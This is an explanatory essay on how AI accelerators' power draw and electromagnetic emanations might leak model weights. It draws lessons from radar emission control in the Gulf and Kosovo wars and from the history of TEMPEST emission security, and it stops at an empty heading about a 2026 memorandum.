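# Electromagnetic and power leakage of AI model weights, and what radar practice teaches about preventing it

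## What an accelerator emits and what there is to steal

Every computer gives off unintended signals, called emanations. The current it draws varies as it works, and the changing currents produce weak electric and magnetic fields around its chips, boards and cables. If an emanation varies with the data inside the machine, a person outside can in principle learn something about that data without breaking in. Ross Anderson's *Side Channels* (2020), a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, describes how intelligence agencies encountered this problem with cipher equipment around the Second World War. Since the late 2010s, academic researchers have been studying whether the power draw of chips running AI models, or the field around them, reveals the model.

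Radar crews face a more direct form of this problem, because a radar finds things by transmitting and a missile can steer towards the transmission. Militaries have learned from this that any emitter helps an adversary find it. An AI data centre also emits signals, though by accident and far more weakly. How much of the lesson applies to it depends on what those signals carry and what the adversary wants.

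### Weights, architecture and inference

Today's AI models are neural networks, which consist of a very large number of simple units, or artificial neurons. A neuron takes a few numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more constant, the bias. With inputs 2, 1 and 3, weights 0.5, −1 and 2, and a bias of 1, it computes

2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) + 3 × 2 + 1 = 7.

It then usually applies a simple fixed function (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero) and passes the result on. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of physical attacks on neural networks, use this weighted sum to show what an attack exploits. The sum depends on the secret weights and on the inputs, which an attacker may know, and the hardware has to handle it at some point.

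Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs are useful. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs. During inference the weights stay fixed while the inputs change, so the same secret numbers pass through the same circuits repeatedly. The architecture is the number, type and size of the model's layers of neurons, and how those layers connect.

An accelerator, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), is a chip that does this arithmetic for many neurons at once. To run a layer of neurons on a batch of inputs, it multiplies two matrices, or tables of numbers. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) point out in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that matrix multiplication takes up most of the arithmetic and running time, and therefore largely determines what the hardware leaks.

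### Why the current depends on the arithmetic

A chip stores and moves numbers as bits, each a 0 or a 1, and transistors switch to change one into the other. In CMOS, the circuit technology of nearly all modern processors, current ideally flows only when a circuit changes state (Agrawal, Archambeault and colleagues, 2002, *The EM Side–Channel(s)*). Real chips also draw some current while idle, but the moment-to-moment variation comes mostly from switching.

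The amount of switching depends partly on the operation. *FinGraV* (2024), a study of GPU power at fine time resolution, found that the first few runs of a large matrix multiplication drew so much power that the chip's firmware cut the clock frequency to limit it. A smaller multiplication drew much less power. Different layers of a model involve multiplications of different sizes, so a recording of power over time can contain traces of the model's structure.

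The energy a circuit uses also depends on the data passing through it. Suppose a circuit receives the two-bit numbers 00, 11, 00, 11 in sequence. Both bits flip at every step, for a total of six flips. If the order is 00, 00, 11, 11 instead, only two bits flip. *Improving Efficiency in Neural Network Accelerator Using Operands Hamming Distance optimization* (2020), a chip-design study, applies this reasoning to the weights of a small trained image classifier. In a detailed simulation of an accelerator, energy use rose almost linearly with the number of bit flips in the stream of weights.

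A data-centre GPU's power draw depends on the values it processes, according to measurements made mostly by engineers who wanted to save electricity. Bhalachandra and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, ran the same matrix multiplication on an Nvidia A100 with a single fixed value and then with random values. The GPU drew 159 watts more with random values, an increase of 67%. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024), in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, changed only the contents of the matrices, not their size, and power draw varied by almost 40%. The GPU drew less power when the matrices had many zeros, sorted values or similar bits, though there were exceptions for similar bits. The trends held on the newer H100, which can draw 700 watts. Gregersen and colleagues suspect that bit flips cause the differences but had not yet isolated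 them.

The values of the weights can also change how long a calculation takes. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, found this by accident while comparing two ways of spreading a model over many chips. On an Nvidia B300, a batch of multiplications took 31.1 milliseconds with random weights drawn from a bell curve and 18.9 milliseconds, or 39% less, with all the weights set to zero. A plausible explanation is that random weights cause more switching, which pushes the chip to its power limit and makes it slow its clock. This is still a guess, because the experiment was a single run that recorded neither power nor clock speed. Gregersen and colleagues used a matrix size small enough to avoid consistent throttling, and their running times stayed constant to within microseconds.

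These percentages come from comparing random numbers with zeros or constants, and no useful model has weights that are all zero or all the same. When Tao and colleagues replaced bell-curve weights with random weights spread evenly over a range, the time changed by 2% in the batch and by about 4% in a single large multiplication. Gregersen and colleagues found that widening or narrowing the bell curve made no significant difference to power. Two trained models of the same shape probably resemble two sets of random numbers far more than they resemble random numbers and zeros, so their total consumption should be close. The information that identifies particular weights has to be in much finer variation, from one moment of the computation to the next.

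Much other activity on the chip can mask the signal from a single number. Bhalachandra and colleagues count 3,456 multiply-and-add units on the A100, each with 192 input bits that may flip in any clock cycle, or more than 660,000 bits in total. A 64-bit number entering one unit accounts for at most 64 of those bits.

### How the variation gets out

The variation can leave the machine as a conducted signal, for example along the power supply line. It can also radiate, because a changing current produces a changing electromagnetic field. The two routes often combine. Anderson gives the example of a building's mains wiring, which can pick up a computer's radio emissions and carry them into the building next door.

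Measuring the supply line captures only the total current flowing into the device. Agrawal and colleagues explain that each active component contributes to the electromagnetic field in its own way, so different signals in the field carry different information about the same clock cycle. They conclude that electromagnetic signals can reveal more than power alone. Their evidence came from smart cards and other cryptographic hardware of around 2002, which was much simpler than a GPU.

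Distance affects the field differently depending on how close one is. In the near field, the region around the source, fields fall off steeply, for a small source roughly with the cube of the distance. In the far field, waves travel freely and their power falls with the square of the distance, so at twice the distance a quarter of the power arrives. Agrawal and colleagues put the limit of the near field at about one wavelength, which is one metre for a signal at 300 megahertz. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, use a common formula from antenna engineering,

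R = 2D² / λ,

where R is the distance at which the far field begins, D the largest dimension of the source and λ the wavelength. For a source half a metre across and a wavelength of 30 centimetres, R comes to about 1.7 metres. For a chip three centimetres across at the same wavelength the formula gives 6 millimetres, which is no help, since it suits sources that are not small compared with the wavelength. For a source as small as a bare chip the one-wavelength rule is the better guide. Boards and cables can act as larger sources than the chip that drives them.

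### Signal, noise and decibels

An eavesdropper's ability to use a signal depends less on its strength than on its strength relative to everything else received with it. The signal-to-noise ratio is the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of the rest, which is called noise. If a recording contains 1 nanowatt of signal and 100 nanowatts of noise, the ratio is 0.01. Noise here includes orderly activity that doesn't interest the eavesdropper, such as other calculations on the same chip.

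Engineers usually express such ratios in decibels (dB), ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 0.01 is −20 dB. A metal enclosure that lets through a thousandth of the power weakens a signal by 30 dB. The scale is useful because multiplying ratios becomes adding decibels. If distance weakens the signal by another 20 dB, the total loss is 50 dB, a factor of 100,000.

An eavesdropper can improve a poor signal-to-noise ratio by averaging many traces, which are recordings of power or field during a computation. Averaging partly cancels noise that varies randomly between traces but preserves a signal that recurs in every trace. Averaging a hundred traces cuts the power of random noise by a factor of 100, which improves the ratio by 20 dB, enough to bring the signal in the example level with the noise. A signal at −60 dB would need a million traces to reach the noise level. These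 figures hold only if the traces line up in time and the noise is random. Noise from other computation that runs in step with the target does not average away.

### Recovering a secret by correlation

Averaging makes a faint pattern visible, but the attacker still has to interpret it. In correlation power analysis, the attacker guesses possible values of the secret, calculates the power draw expected for each, and checks which prediction best fits the measurements.

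Suppose a chip multiplies known inputs by a secret whole number, either 3 or 5. On the simplest assumption, it draws slightly more current when the product has more ones in binary. When the input is 3, the product is 9 (1001) or 15 (1111), so the chip should draw more current if the secret is 5. When the input is 5, the product is 15 (1111) or 25 (11001), so it should draw less current if the secret is 5. Over many inputs, the two possible secrets therefore produce different patterns of current. In any one trace, activity elsewhere on the chip hides the difference. Over enough traces, this unrelated variation cancels out, and the measurements match the pattern for the actual secret more closely.

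Cryptographers invented side-channel analysis in the 1990s to recover keys from small devices such as smart cards. At the end of that decade, Paul Kocher's differential power analysis showed that statistics over many traces could extract a key. According to Anderson, the discovery delayed the use of smart cards in banking and elsewhere by two to three years, because every card then on sale was vulnerable. *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model* (Brier, Clavier and Olivier, 2004), written at the card maker Gemplus, gave the method its present form. It models the current as a term proportional to the number of bits that flip, plus a term for everything else, and ranks guesses by how strongly the predicted and measured current correlate.

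Much of the method's power comes from testing a secret in pieces. A 128-bit key for the standard cipher AES has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try. But the cipher handles the key in 16 pieces of eight bits, each with only 256 possible values, so an attacker who can test the pieces separately has 4,096 guesses to consider.

The same reasoning applies to a neural network. The inputs take the place of the known message, the weights take the place of the key, and the running sum inside a neuron is the value whose bits flip. However, *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) contrasts the short, fixed length of a key with the millions or billions of parameters in a network. An attacker does have one advantage with a model, which may work almost as well with slightly wrong weights, whereas a slightly wrong key is worthless. Even so, Qaiss and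 colleagues describe the exact recovery of a full set of weights under realistic conditions as an open challenge.

The published attacks also rely on assumptions that favor the attacker. Horváth and colleagues list the recurring ones: the attacker is physically close to hardware without countermeasures, can record its power or field, and has an identical device to study. Attacks on weights further assume that the attacker knows the inputs and either knows the architecture or has already worked it out.

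### Side channels and covert channels

Power draw and emanations are side channels, physical by-products of computing from which someone can infer a secret. A covert channel may use the same physics, but its sender transmits deliberately. The glossary entry *covert channel* from NIST, the US standards institute, requires "two cooperating entities" that pass information in violation of a system's security policy.

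Anderson gives an example of both from his schooldays. In 1972 the Glasgow Schools' Computer Centre had an IBM 1401, and a radio in the machine room, tuned to the computer's clock, gave a loud whistle that changed with the data. Some people used the whistle to find faults in their programs, which made it a side channel. A schoolmate then wrote subroutines of different lengths and called them in sequence to play a tune. The hardware was the same, but the program now controlled what the radio picked up.

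This difference matters when judging how far a signal can reach. Malicious software already inside a machine can choose the activity that emits the strongest signal, slow it down and repeat it until a receiver gets the message. An AI model's computation isn't adjusted in these ways to help an eavesdropper. A long range for a covert channel therefore shows that some signal gets out, but not that weights could be inferred at the same distance.

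### Four things an emission can give away

"Leakage" covers several kinds of information, and they demand very different things of the signal.

An emission can reveal that a machine exists and where it is, as long as the signal stands out from its surroundings. The signal does not have to depend on the data being processed, just as a missile can home on a radar without decoding anything from its signal.

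A leaked signal can reveal whether the machine is idle or busy, when a job starts and stops, and perhaps what kind of job it is. For this, the signal has to change with the workload, but slow, coarse changes are enough. Horváth and colleagues treat the inputs to a model, such as a medical image or a user's prompt, as a separate target. Inputs also belong under activity, but recovering them takes much finer detail than telling a busy machine from an idle one.

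Leakage can reveal a model's architecture, because layers of different types and sizes differ in how long they run and how much power they draw. Developers often keep the architecture secret, but it is usually a variation on a common design, so an attacker can start from a list of candidates. The architecture may be useful to a thief mainly for extracting the weights. Every weight-extraction method in the survey by Horváth and colleagues either recovers the architecture first or assumes that the attacker has it.

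The signal can also reveal the weights, which are what the developer paid for. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training models such as GPT-4, and anyone who has both the weights and the architecture can run the model without bearing that cost. Weights are also the hardest to recover. The signal has to vary with the values of individual numbers, even though hundreds of thousands of bits may be flipping in the same clock cycle, and the eavesdropper has to work out the values of billions of weights.

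## Why a transmitting radar can be attacked and how operators respond

An adversary needs only a radar's location to attack it, and the radar's own signal reveals that location. An anti-radiation missile uses a receiver to find the signal's direction and steers toward the source, without needing to transmit anything itself. The same method works against jammers and some communications radios.

Early missiles of this kind, such as the American Shrike of the 1960s, could follow only a live signal, so radar crews learned to switch off when a missile was approaching and switch on again later. Newer types, including the American HARM (high-speed anti-radiation missile), have motion sensors that keep them flying in the radar's last known direction, though the error grows the longer the radar stays off. The British ALARM could instead open a parachute, drift down until the radar transmitted again,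 and then relight its motor.

### The listener's advantage

A radar finds an aircraft by sending out a signal and detecting the echo. The signal has to travel to the aircraft and back, but someone listening on the aircraft receives it after one trip, which gives the listener a large advantage.

At a distance R, the transmitted power has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πR². The listener therefore receives

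P = E × A / (4πR²),

where E is the power sent in the listener's direction (counting the antenna's focusing effect) and A is the effective area of the listener's antenna. The echo spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back, so the radar receives

P = E × σ × A / (4πR²)².

Here A is the effective area of the radar's antenna, and σ is the target's radar cross-section, a measure in square metres of how large it appears to the radar. If the distance doubles, the listener receives a quarter as much power, a loss of 6 dB. The echo falls to a sixteenth, a loss of 12 dB, according to *Two-Way Radar Equation (Monostatic)*, a chapter from a US Navy handbook.

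A later edition, the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (2012), works through an example in which a radar transmits 10 kilowatts towards an aircraft 31 kilometres away. The aircraft's receiver gets about 0.6 microwatts, and the radar gets an echo of about 18 picowatts (trillionths of a watt). The aircraft therefore receives roughly 34,000 times as much power as the radar does (45 dB more), even though its antenna is far less sensitive. At 62 kilometres, the aircraft receives 0.15 microwatts and the echo drops to 1.1 picowatts, so the ratio rises to about 135,000. By the same arithmetic, the signal at the aircraft would fall to 18 picowatts only at about 5,700 kilometres, far beyond the distance at which the curve of the Earth would block it.

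Increasing a radar's power makes it detectable from farther away. Doubling its range through power alone takes 16 times as much power, which quadruples the distance at which a given listener can pick up its signal.

Two handicaps reduce the listener's 45 dB lead. A radar's receiver can be tuned to the exact signal the radar transmits, while a listener who doesn't know the frequency has to cover a wide band, which lets in more noise. The example also assumes that the radar's beam points straight at the aircraft. Antennas send much less power in other directions, so a listener off to one side receives a weaker signal. These handicaps rarely cancel the lead against an ordinary pulsed radar.

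### What the responses cost

The simplest response is to switch the radar off. *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge* (Lambeth, 2002) recounts that coalition sensors logged nearly 100 Iraqi radar emissions in the first four hours of the 1991 Gulf War. Coalition aircraft fired more than 500 HARMs in the first day, and by the sixth day emissions from Iraqi air defences had dropped by 95%. Switching off protected the radars from these homing missiles, but it also left Iraqi crews without the guidance their own missiles needed, and the coalition then destroyed the sites with bombs and other weapons that do not need a radar signal.

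Navies routinely practise radio silence, which they call emission control. RF Cafe's copy of the *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* gives the limit as a hundredth of a trillionth of a watt per square metre at a distance of one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres), which corresponds to about 0.4 microwatts at the source. Equipment can exceed this limit without anyone transmitting on purpose. For instance, many radio receivers contain an oscillator, and some of its signal can leak out through the antenna. The limit therefore also applies to leaks from seams and connectors. It is meant to keep an enemy from detecting the leak and does not address what the leak might reveal.

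Crews who can't stay silent can transmit in short bursts. This works only if they already know, from another source, roughly when and where to look. GAO's *Electronic Warfare* (2001), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how countries linked their radars into networks and added passive sensors, such as detectors of engine heat. A missile battery on such a network can track aircraft while its own radar is off. The battery then depends on the network, and some other radar in it usually still has to transmit.

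A crew that fires and then drives away can survive even if the enemy located its radar precisely, because the radar is no longer at that position. But the crew can't defend anything while it packs up and drives, and it needs passable roads.

A decoy transmitter gives the missile a different source to home on. It has to imitate the radar closely, transmit when the radar does, and stand far enough away that a hit on the decoy spares the radar. The crew also has to replace it if it is destroyed. Attackers also use decoys. In 1991, US forces sent unmanned decoys towards Iraq, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Airborne Electronic Warfare* (2001), Iraqi operators often mistook them for manned aircraft and tracked them with their fire-control radars. This revealed the radars' positions. For a later model, the US military aimed for a price below $30,000 per decoy, so that it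 could afford to lose many of them.

Engineers can also make the signal harder to notice. Radars with a "low probability of intercept" keep their peak power low and spread the signal over more time or a wider range of frequencies, as a technical guide by the software company MathWorks explains. For example, a radar that sends 10 watts for a millisecond emits the same total energy as one that sends 10 kilowatts for a microsecond. The radar's receiver has a copy of the waveform and can add up the echo over the whole millisecond, so its range need not change. A listener that responds only to peak power receives a thousandth as much, so the distance at which it can detect the radar shrinks by a factor of about 32.

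A listener that can add up a signal over time recovers some of this loss. MathWorks notes that a radar may be hard for one type of receiver to intercept but not for another, so *Low probability of intercept radar*, a 1985 engineering paper, compares how far away the radar can detect a target with how far away the target can detect the radar. The comparison gets worse for the radar as the range grows, because each doubling of its detection range still takes 16 times the energy. The technique is most useful at short range, and it requires more complex signal processing.

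### When the jammer becomes the target

An aircraft can try to hide from a radar by jamming it with noise or false signals that drown out the echo. The jammer has the same advantage as the listener because its signal travels only one way. In the example from the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division, the aircraft reflects the equivalent of about 0.07 watts back towards the 10-kilowatt radar. If the jammer transmits about 0.19 watts, its signal arrives two and a half times as strong as the echo. This advantage shrinks as the aircraft gets closer because the echo strengthens faster than the jamming signal.

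But a jammer is also an emitter, often a powerful and continuous one. Missiles with a "home-on-jam" mode normally steer by radar and switch to following the jamming signal when it becomes too strong for the radar to work. The Soviet Union added a related mode to its S-75 air-defence missile after meeting American-built jammers in Vietnam and the Middle East. The noise from an aircraft's jamming pod revealed the aircraft's direction, so the missile site could lock on to it and aim without transmitting a radar signal that an anti-radiation missile could follow. Some satellite-guided bombs can now home on a transmitter that is jamming their navigation signal.

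Jamming can therefore hide an echo while making the aircraft that carries the jammer easier to find. Air forces reduce this danger by jamming from a separate aircraft further back, but how well the jamming works then depends heavily on that aircraft's distance and direction. When Serbian forces shot down an American F-117 stealth aircraft in 1999, the supporting jammer was reportedly 80 to 100 miles away and poorly aligned with the radars it was supposed to disrupt, according to Lambeth.

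### Kosovo, 1999

NATO's 78-day air war against Yugoslavia, from March to June 1999, is one of the best-documented contests between anti-radiation missiles and radar crews trying not to be found. The Serbian crews had studied how US aircraft dealt with Iraqi radars in the years after the Gulf War, and they dispersed their batteries before the first strikes. The commander of a US Marine detachment that flew jamming aircraft said that during the war the crews would transmit for about 20 seconds and then shut down.

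NATO aircraft fired at least 743 HARMs, by Lambeth's account. Well over half were fired pre-emptively rather than in response to a radar that had just come on. Responding was often too slow, because by the time an escorting aircraft had detected a launch and fired a HARM, the Serbian missile had usually finished its flight. The Congressional Research Service says the HARM of that period also quickly lost its guidance once a radar shut down, even briefly.

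It is unclear how many radars HARMs destroyed, because public figures count missile units and do not separate losses to HARMs from losses to bombs. In the final week, NATO could confirm destroying only three of about 25 mobile SA-6 batteries, according to Lambeth. The Congressional Research Service reports that two of 22 batteries were destroyed, but does not say which types it counted. Preliminary Pentagon figures in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Echoes From Allied Force* (1999) also put SA-6 losses at three batteries (10%), but put losses of the older SA-3 at ten battalions (70%). Mobility probably explains much of this gap. *Hostile Airspace*, by the US Air Force historian McLaughlin, says the SA-6 was highly mobile and its crews could fire and leave before NATO responded.

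Serbian air defences survived, but according to GAO, the Serbs could not use them and protect them at the same time. Serbian crews fired more than 800 missiles and brought down two aircraft, the F-117 and an F-16. Lambeth reports that perhaps a third of the launches were guided. Cohen and Shelton (2000), the US defence secretary and the country's top military officer, told Congress that the Serbs gave up many of the advantages of "a connected and continuously operating system" in return for a few tactical surprises. They judged the defences "almost ineffective".

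According to McLaughlin, the Serbs fired as many missiles on the last day as on the first, which is a more favourable measure of their performance. But Lambeth says they fired only a few on the first night. The comparison is good evidence that the defences survived, but weak evidence that they could stop an air campaign.

The low number of aircraft lost reflects more than the effect of anti-radiation missiles. NATO also jammed radars, flew mostly above 15,000 feet and used 1,479 towed decoys to draw missiles away from aircraft. These measures worked together. Jamming an early-warning radar sometimes forced a surface-to-air missile crew to turn on its fire-control radar, which exposed that radar to a HARM.

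The hidden batteries hampered NATO too. US and allied aircraft flew some 38,000 sorties, 4,500 of them to suppress air defences, by the Congressional Research Service's count. GAO reports that the threat kept Apache attack helicopters out of combat and stretched the American fleet of jamming aircraft to its limits. The loss of the F-117 shows why NATO couldn't ignore a radar that was usually off. F-117s had flown much the same routes for four nights, so crews on the ground had a good idea of where to look and needed to transmit very little. Aircraft carrying HARMs might have deterred the battery from switching on its radar, but they had already left the area.

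NATO pilots had some success when they found a radar by its emissions and destroyed it with a weapon that did not home on them. A participant described one case in which an F-16 damaged an early-warning radar in Montenegro with a HARM, and a second F-16 then destroyed it with a laser-guided bomb. This tactic requires fast communication. One Air Force general complained that it took days to locate emissions and get the information to the crews flying bombing missions, by which time a mobile battery could have moved.

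Staying silent was also easier for the Serbs than it would have been for many defenders, because NATO had trouble finding the Serbian army's vehicles in Kosovo. Lambeth suggests that heavy losses on the ground would have led the army to demand more aggressive air defence. The batteries would then have had to transmit more, and NATO would probably have destroyed more of them and lost more aircraft.

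### The premises of the beacon lesson

The saying that any emitter is a beacon for an adversary sums up this experience. It holds in a particular case only if four things are true.

1. **The target must emit.** A radar has to transmit in order to see, so silence costs it its function. The premise weakens when another sensor can do the job, as when Serbian batteries received tracking data over buried landlines from radars elsewhere.

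2. **The adversary can receive the emission at a useful range.** For radar, the one-way path makes this easy, and the useful range is one from which an aircraft can launch a missile. Low-power waveforms and short bursts attack this premise by leaving the listener too little signal or too little time.

3. **The emission carries what the adversary wants.** An anti-radiation missile needs only a direction, which almost any signal strong enough to detect provides. The radar's operators can't remove that information by encrypting or disguising the signal. They can only make it out of date by moving, or misleading by adding decoys. An adversary who wanted to know the battery's orders would learn little from the same signal.

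4. **Acting on the emission costs less than the alternatives.** Against a radar that is transmitting, a homing missile saves the attacker a search for a vehicle that may be hidden in a wood or a barn. Once the attacker knows the position from another source, the emission is no longer needed. In Iraq, the coalition turned to ordinary bombs after the radars had fallen silent.

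## Emission security for equipment that leaks information

A cipher machine resembles an AI accelerator more closely than a radar does. Its stray signals can reveal the text passing through it, so they are useful even to an adversary who already knows where the machine is. The US government has worked on this problem, with interruptions, since the Second World War, and uses the code name TEMPEST for studying and controlling such signals.

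### Varick Street and after

During World War II, the US Army and Navy encrypted teletypewriter messages with one-time tapes, strips of random characters that a machine combined with the message one character at a time. This cipher is mathematically unbreakable if the tape is truly random and never reused. The Bell telephone company supplied the combining machine, the 131-B2 mixer. *TEMPEST*, an internal history that the US National Security Agency wrote in 1972 and declassified in 2007, reports that when Bell tested a mixer, a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory each time the machine stepped. A researcher examined the spikes and found that they revealed the message. The cipher didn't prevent this leak because the machine had to handle the plain text to encrypt it.

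The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit the effect outside a laboratory and asked for proof. Bell's engineers moved into a building on Varick Street in New York, across the road from a Signal Corps cipher centre about 80 feet (24 metres) away. They recorded signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text.

A teletypewriter was an easy target by modern standards. It sent each character as five on-or-off pulses, which allow only 32 patterns, and the predictability of ordinary language helps a reader fill in gaps. The Varick Street interception showed that a machine's accidental signals can carry its secrets across a street. But an accelerator does far more at once than a teletypewriter, so we can't infer from that interception how far away anyone could read a model's weights.

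Bell built a modified mixer that contained the signals by enclosing almost the whole machine. The enclosure trapped heat, made maintenance very difficult and got in the way of the controls. The Signal Corps rejected it and told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around their communications centres. Taken literally, that zone reached only 50 feet from its middle, but the Bell engineers had picked up signals from 80 feet away.

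After the war, most of the people involved left and the files were lost. The CIA rediscovered the problem in 1951, when it read plain text from the same model of mixer about a quarter of a mile down the signal line. Filters on the power and signal lines reduced that leakage fairly well, but the mixers still radiated through the air. Government engineers then examined every other cipher machine they had. According to NSA, "Everything tested radiated, and radiated rather prolifically." In machines that encrypted with rotating wheels, the voltage on the power line changed with the number of wheels moving. This leak resembles the power side channels in AI chips because the line carried information about the machine's internal workings, not just the message.

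By 1955 the engineers had tried several ways to keep the signals from revealing information. They modified teletypewriters so that all the relays switched together, which produced one spike per character instead of five. But the size of the spike still depended on the character, so analysts could still identify it quickly. A ten-wire system was meant to make every character emit the same signal, but keeping it balanced was impractical. For a time, the engineers also replaced electrical parts with hydraulic ones. NSA admits that new leaks were found faster than they could be suppressed.

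Other governments seem to have been interested too. In 1962 an American officer doing a routine inspection around a small cipher centre in Japan found an antenna hidden under the eaves of a hospital carport about 100 feet away. It was gone by the next day. Two years later, Americans found more than 40 microphones in their Moscow embassy and a metal grid buried in the ceiling above the communications area. These finds are evidence that someone was trying to intercept emissions, but they don't show whether it worked.

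### Position and content

Unlike a radar, a cipher machine or an accelerator doesn't need its emissions to work, so its owner can suppress them. The first premise of the beacon lesson, that the target must emit, is therefore weaker for computers. It still partly holds because suppression has drawbacks, as Bell's overheated mixer showed.

A radar's signal is dangerous because it gives away the radar's position, whereas TEMPEST is concerned only with what GAO's *DOD TEMPEST Protection* (1986) calls "unintentional intelligence-bearing signals". A faint signal that changes with the data may therefore be more dangerous in this sense than a strong one that doesn't. Soviet rules published in 1954 set much stricter limits on radio interference from teletypewriters than from industrial motors, although the teletypewriters produced much less of it. Protecting radio reception would not explain that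 choice, and NSA took it as a hint that the Soviets already knew about the TEMPEST problem.

An eavesdropper needs a much better signal to read content than to find the direction of its source. Reading requires telling one character or number from another, so the eavesdropper usually has to get much closer.

But stolen content can stay useful for longer than the position of a mobile radar. The Bell engineers could record first and work out the text later. For NSA, the worst leak was one that let an eavesdropper recover a machine's key, because the key decrypts every message encrypted with it. Those keys changed daily, but a model's weights may stay in use for months, so an eavesdropper could record them in use many times, and a rival could run a stolen copy long after the recording ended.

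### The four classic responses

*Background on TEMPEST* (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026), a Congressional Research Service memorandum to Senator Ron Wyden, lists four main responses that the US government has used since the war. All four date from the first decade after the Bell discovery.

**Distance** weakens the signal before it reaches anyone who could record it. The defender has to control the space in between, or at least be able to search it and remove a receiver. After the 1951 rediscovery, a letter to American signals-intelligence units asked for a zone of 200 feet in every direction. At that distance, a freely travelling wave has one-sixteenth of the power it has at the wartime radius of 50 feet, a reduction of 12 dB. NSA calls the figure "quite arbitrary". It was the largest zone that most stations could reasonably maintain, although the agency also believed that reading signals from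 that far away would be extremely difficult with the instruments of the time. Distance helps much less when a signal travels along a cable or a water pipe, which NSA says may carry it a mile or more.

**Shielding** surrounds the device or the whole room with metal. It works against radiated signals and magnetic fields, but every shield needs openings for power, data, cooling and people. The US government uses shielding in the secure rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence.

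**Filtering** blocks unwanted signals on the lines that have to pass through the shield. Bell's engineers used the word in this sense. Jaikaran and Benson define it more broadly, to include adding radiation or sound that interferes with an emanation. The older meaning is more useful, because added radiation is a form of noise cover.

**Noise cover** hides one machine's signal among others. Government texts call it masking, a word cryptographers use for something different. Units that couldn't control a 200-foot zone could instead run at least ten teletypewriters at once, or ask for a waiver. If all ten signals arrive equally strong, the other nine together have nine times the power of the one the eavesdropper wants, a signal-to-noise ratio of about −10 dB. The eavesdropper can overcome that by averaging if the signal repeats. Noise cover is therefore a weaker defence for weights than it was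 for messages, because a model uses the same weights at every inference, whereas a teletyped message was normally sent once.

Each response covers a different route, and a defence that ignores one route can fail completely. The filters of 1951 did not reduce the radiated signal. When NSA studied whether microphones could recover secrets from a machine's noise, it found that soundproofing a room with ordinary acoustic tiles helped the eavesdropper by reducing echoes.

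### Keeping RED apart from BLACK

Military engineers keep two classes of equipment apart so that nearby cables don't pick up a machine's signals and carry them out of the building. RED equipment processes classified information in plain text, and BLACK equipment processes information that is encrypted or unclassified. *MIL-HDBK-232A*, a Department of Defense installation handbook, warns that this separation is not the same as TEMPEST, although people often use the terms interchangeably. Emanation problems can remain even when RED and BLACK equipment are properly separated, for instance because a RED machine radiates through a window.

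Under a Defense Department security checklist of December 2025, inspectors must still check the distance between RED processors and BLACK equipment. The first distance given in the checklist item, which STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST* (2025) reproduces, is one metre.

In an AI data centre, the accelerators would be RED because they have to work with decrypted weights at some point, and network cables carrying encrypted traffic would be BLACK. The power supply does not fit neatly into either category because it enters from outside and feeds the accelerators. The operator cannot separate the two by distance, so has to rely on filtering.

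### Policy and the 1986 audit

Emission security spread slowly through the government. The United States Intelligence Board's *Naval Security Station Briefing* (1961) announced a talk for officials from several agencies, with a demonstration of how to pick up emanations from communications equipment. A national policy, which GAO dates to 16 January 1981, instructed federal agencies to protect classified information against such emanations. It made the head of each agency responsible for managing the risk and ensuring that contractors complied, while NSA supplied guidance and technical analysis. Jaikaran and Benson credit the policy to the Reagan administration, but Reagan had not yet taken office on that date.

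GAO visited 23 Defense Department offices and installations and 23 contractors to check how well the department was following the policy. It found both too much protection and too little. The secret national procedures of 1984 set out how agencies should determine which countermeasures a site needed, but by May 1986 the department had issued no regulation to put them into effect, and its own regulation dated from 1968. Two of the ten Air Force TEMPEST officers GAO visited did not have the new procedures, and four of the other eight were still following older, stricter rules.

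Many military sites therefore bought protected equipment for all classified work without asking whether they needed it. Total spending was unknown, but a Pentagon commission estimated it at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The Air Force estimated that protection added about 25% to the price of equipment, while industry sources said it could more than double the price. Evaluations often saved money. One contractor saved an estimated $800,000 by replacing two planned shielded enclosures with cheaper measures that were still effective.

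An Air Force audit of 214 contractor systems found that most were processing classified information without the required TEMPEST inspection, so nobody had evaluated the risk. Some military officials assumed that the Defense Investigative Service, which inspected contractors, would decide what protection they needed. But the service had no power to reject a system on TEMPEST grounds, and its inspectors often checked only that the contractor had written a plan.

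The department responded with a classified directive in February 1990. According to GAO, the directive required evaluations before countermeasures above a certain cost, and made the director of the Defense Investigative Service responsible for monitoring contractors. *NSTISSI 7000*, an instruction from NSTISSC, the government committee then in charge of the security of such systems, follows the same approach. A specialist has to carry out or confirm the review of a site, but the review may conclude that the site needs no countermeasures. If it needs them, the specialist recommends the most cost-effective ones.

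The 1986 audit is good evidence about how countermeasures were managed, since GAO looked at whether the right people had evaluated, bought and inspected them. But GAO did not measure how much information still escaped from the sites that had them, so the audit is weak evidence about how well they worked.

### What researchers have shown in public

Researchers outside government have published demonstrations on everyday equipment. Jaikaran and Benson list work that recovered keystrokes from the electromagnetic emanations of wired and wireless keyboards (2009), reconstructed the picture on LCD televisions (2013), and reconstructed pictures from the emanations of video cables (2020). IEEE's overview *Tempest / Data Security* says that reconstructing the picture on older cathode-ray monitors has been possible from up to a kilometre away with a directional antenna. These targets suit an eavesdropper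 because a screen redraws a still picture dozens of times a second, which provides many copies to average, and a keyboard has only about a hundred keys. A blurred picture is also useful if it is still readable.

### The 2026 memorandum and the request to GAO

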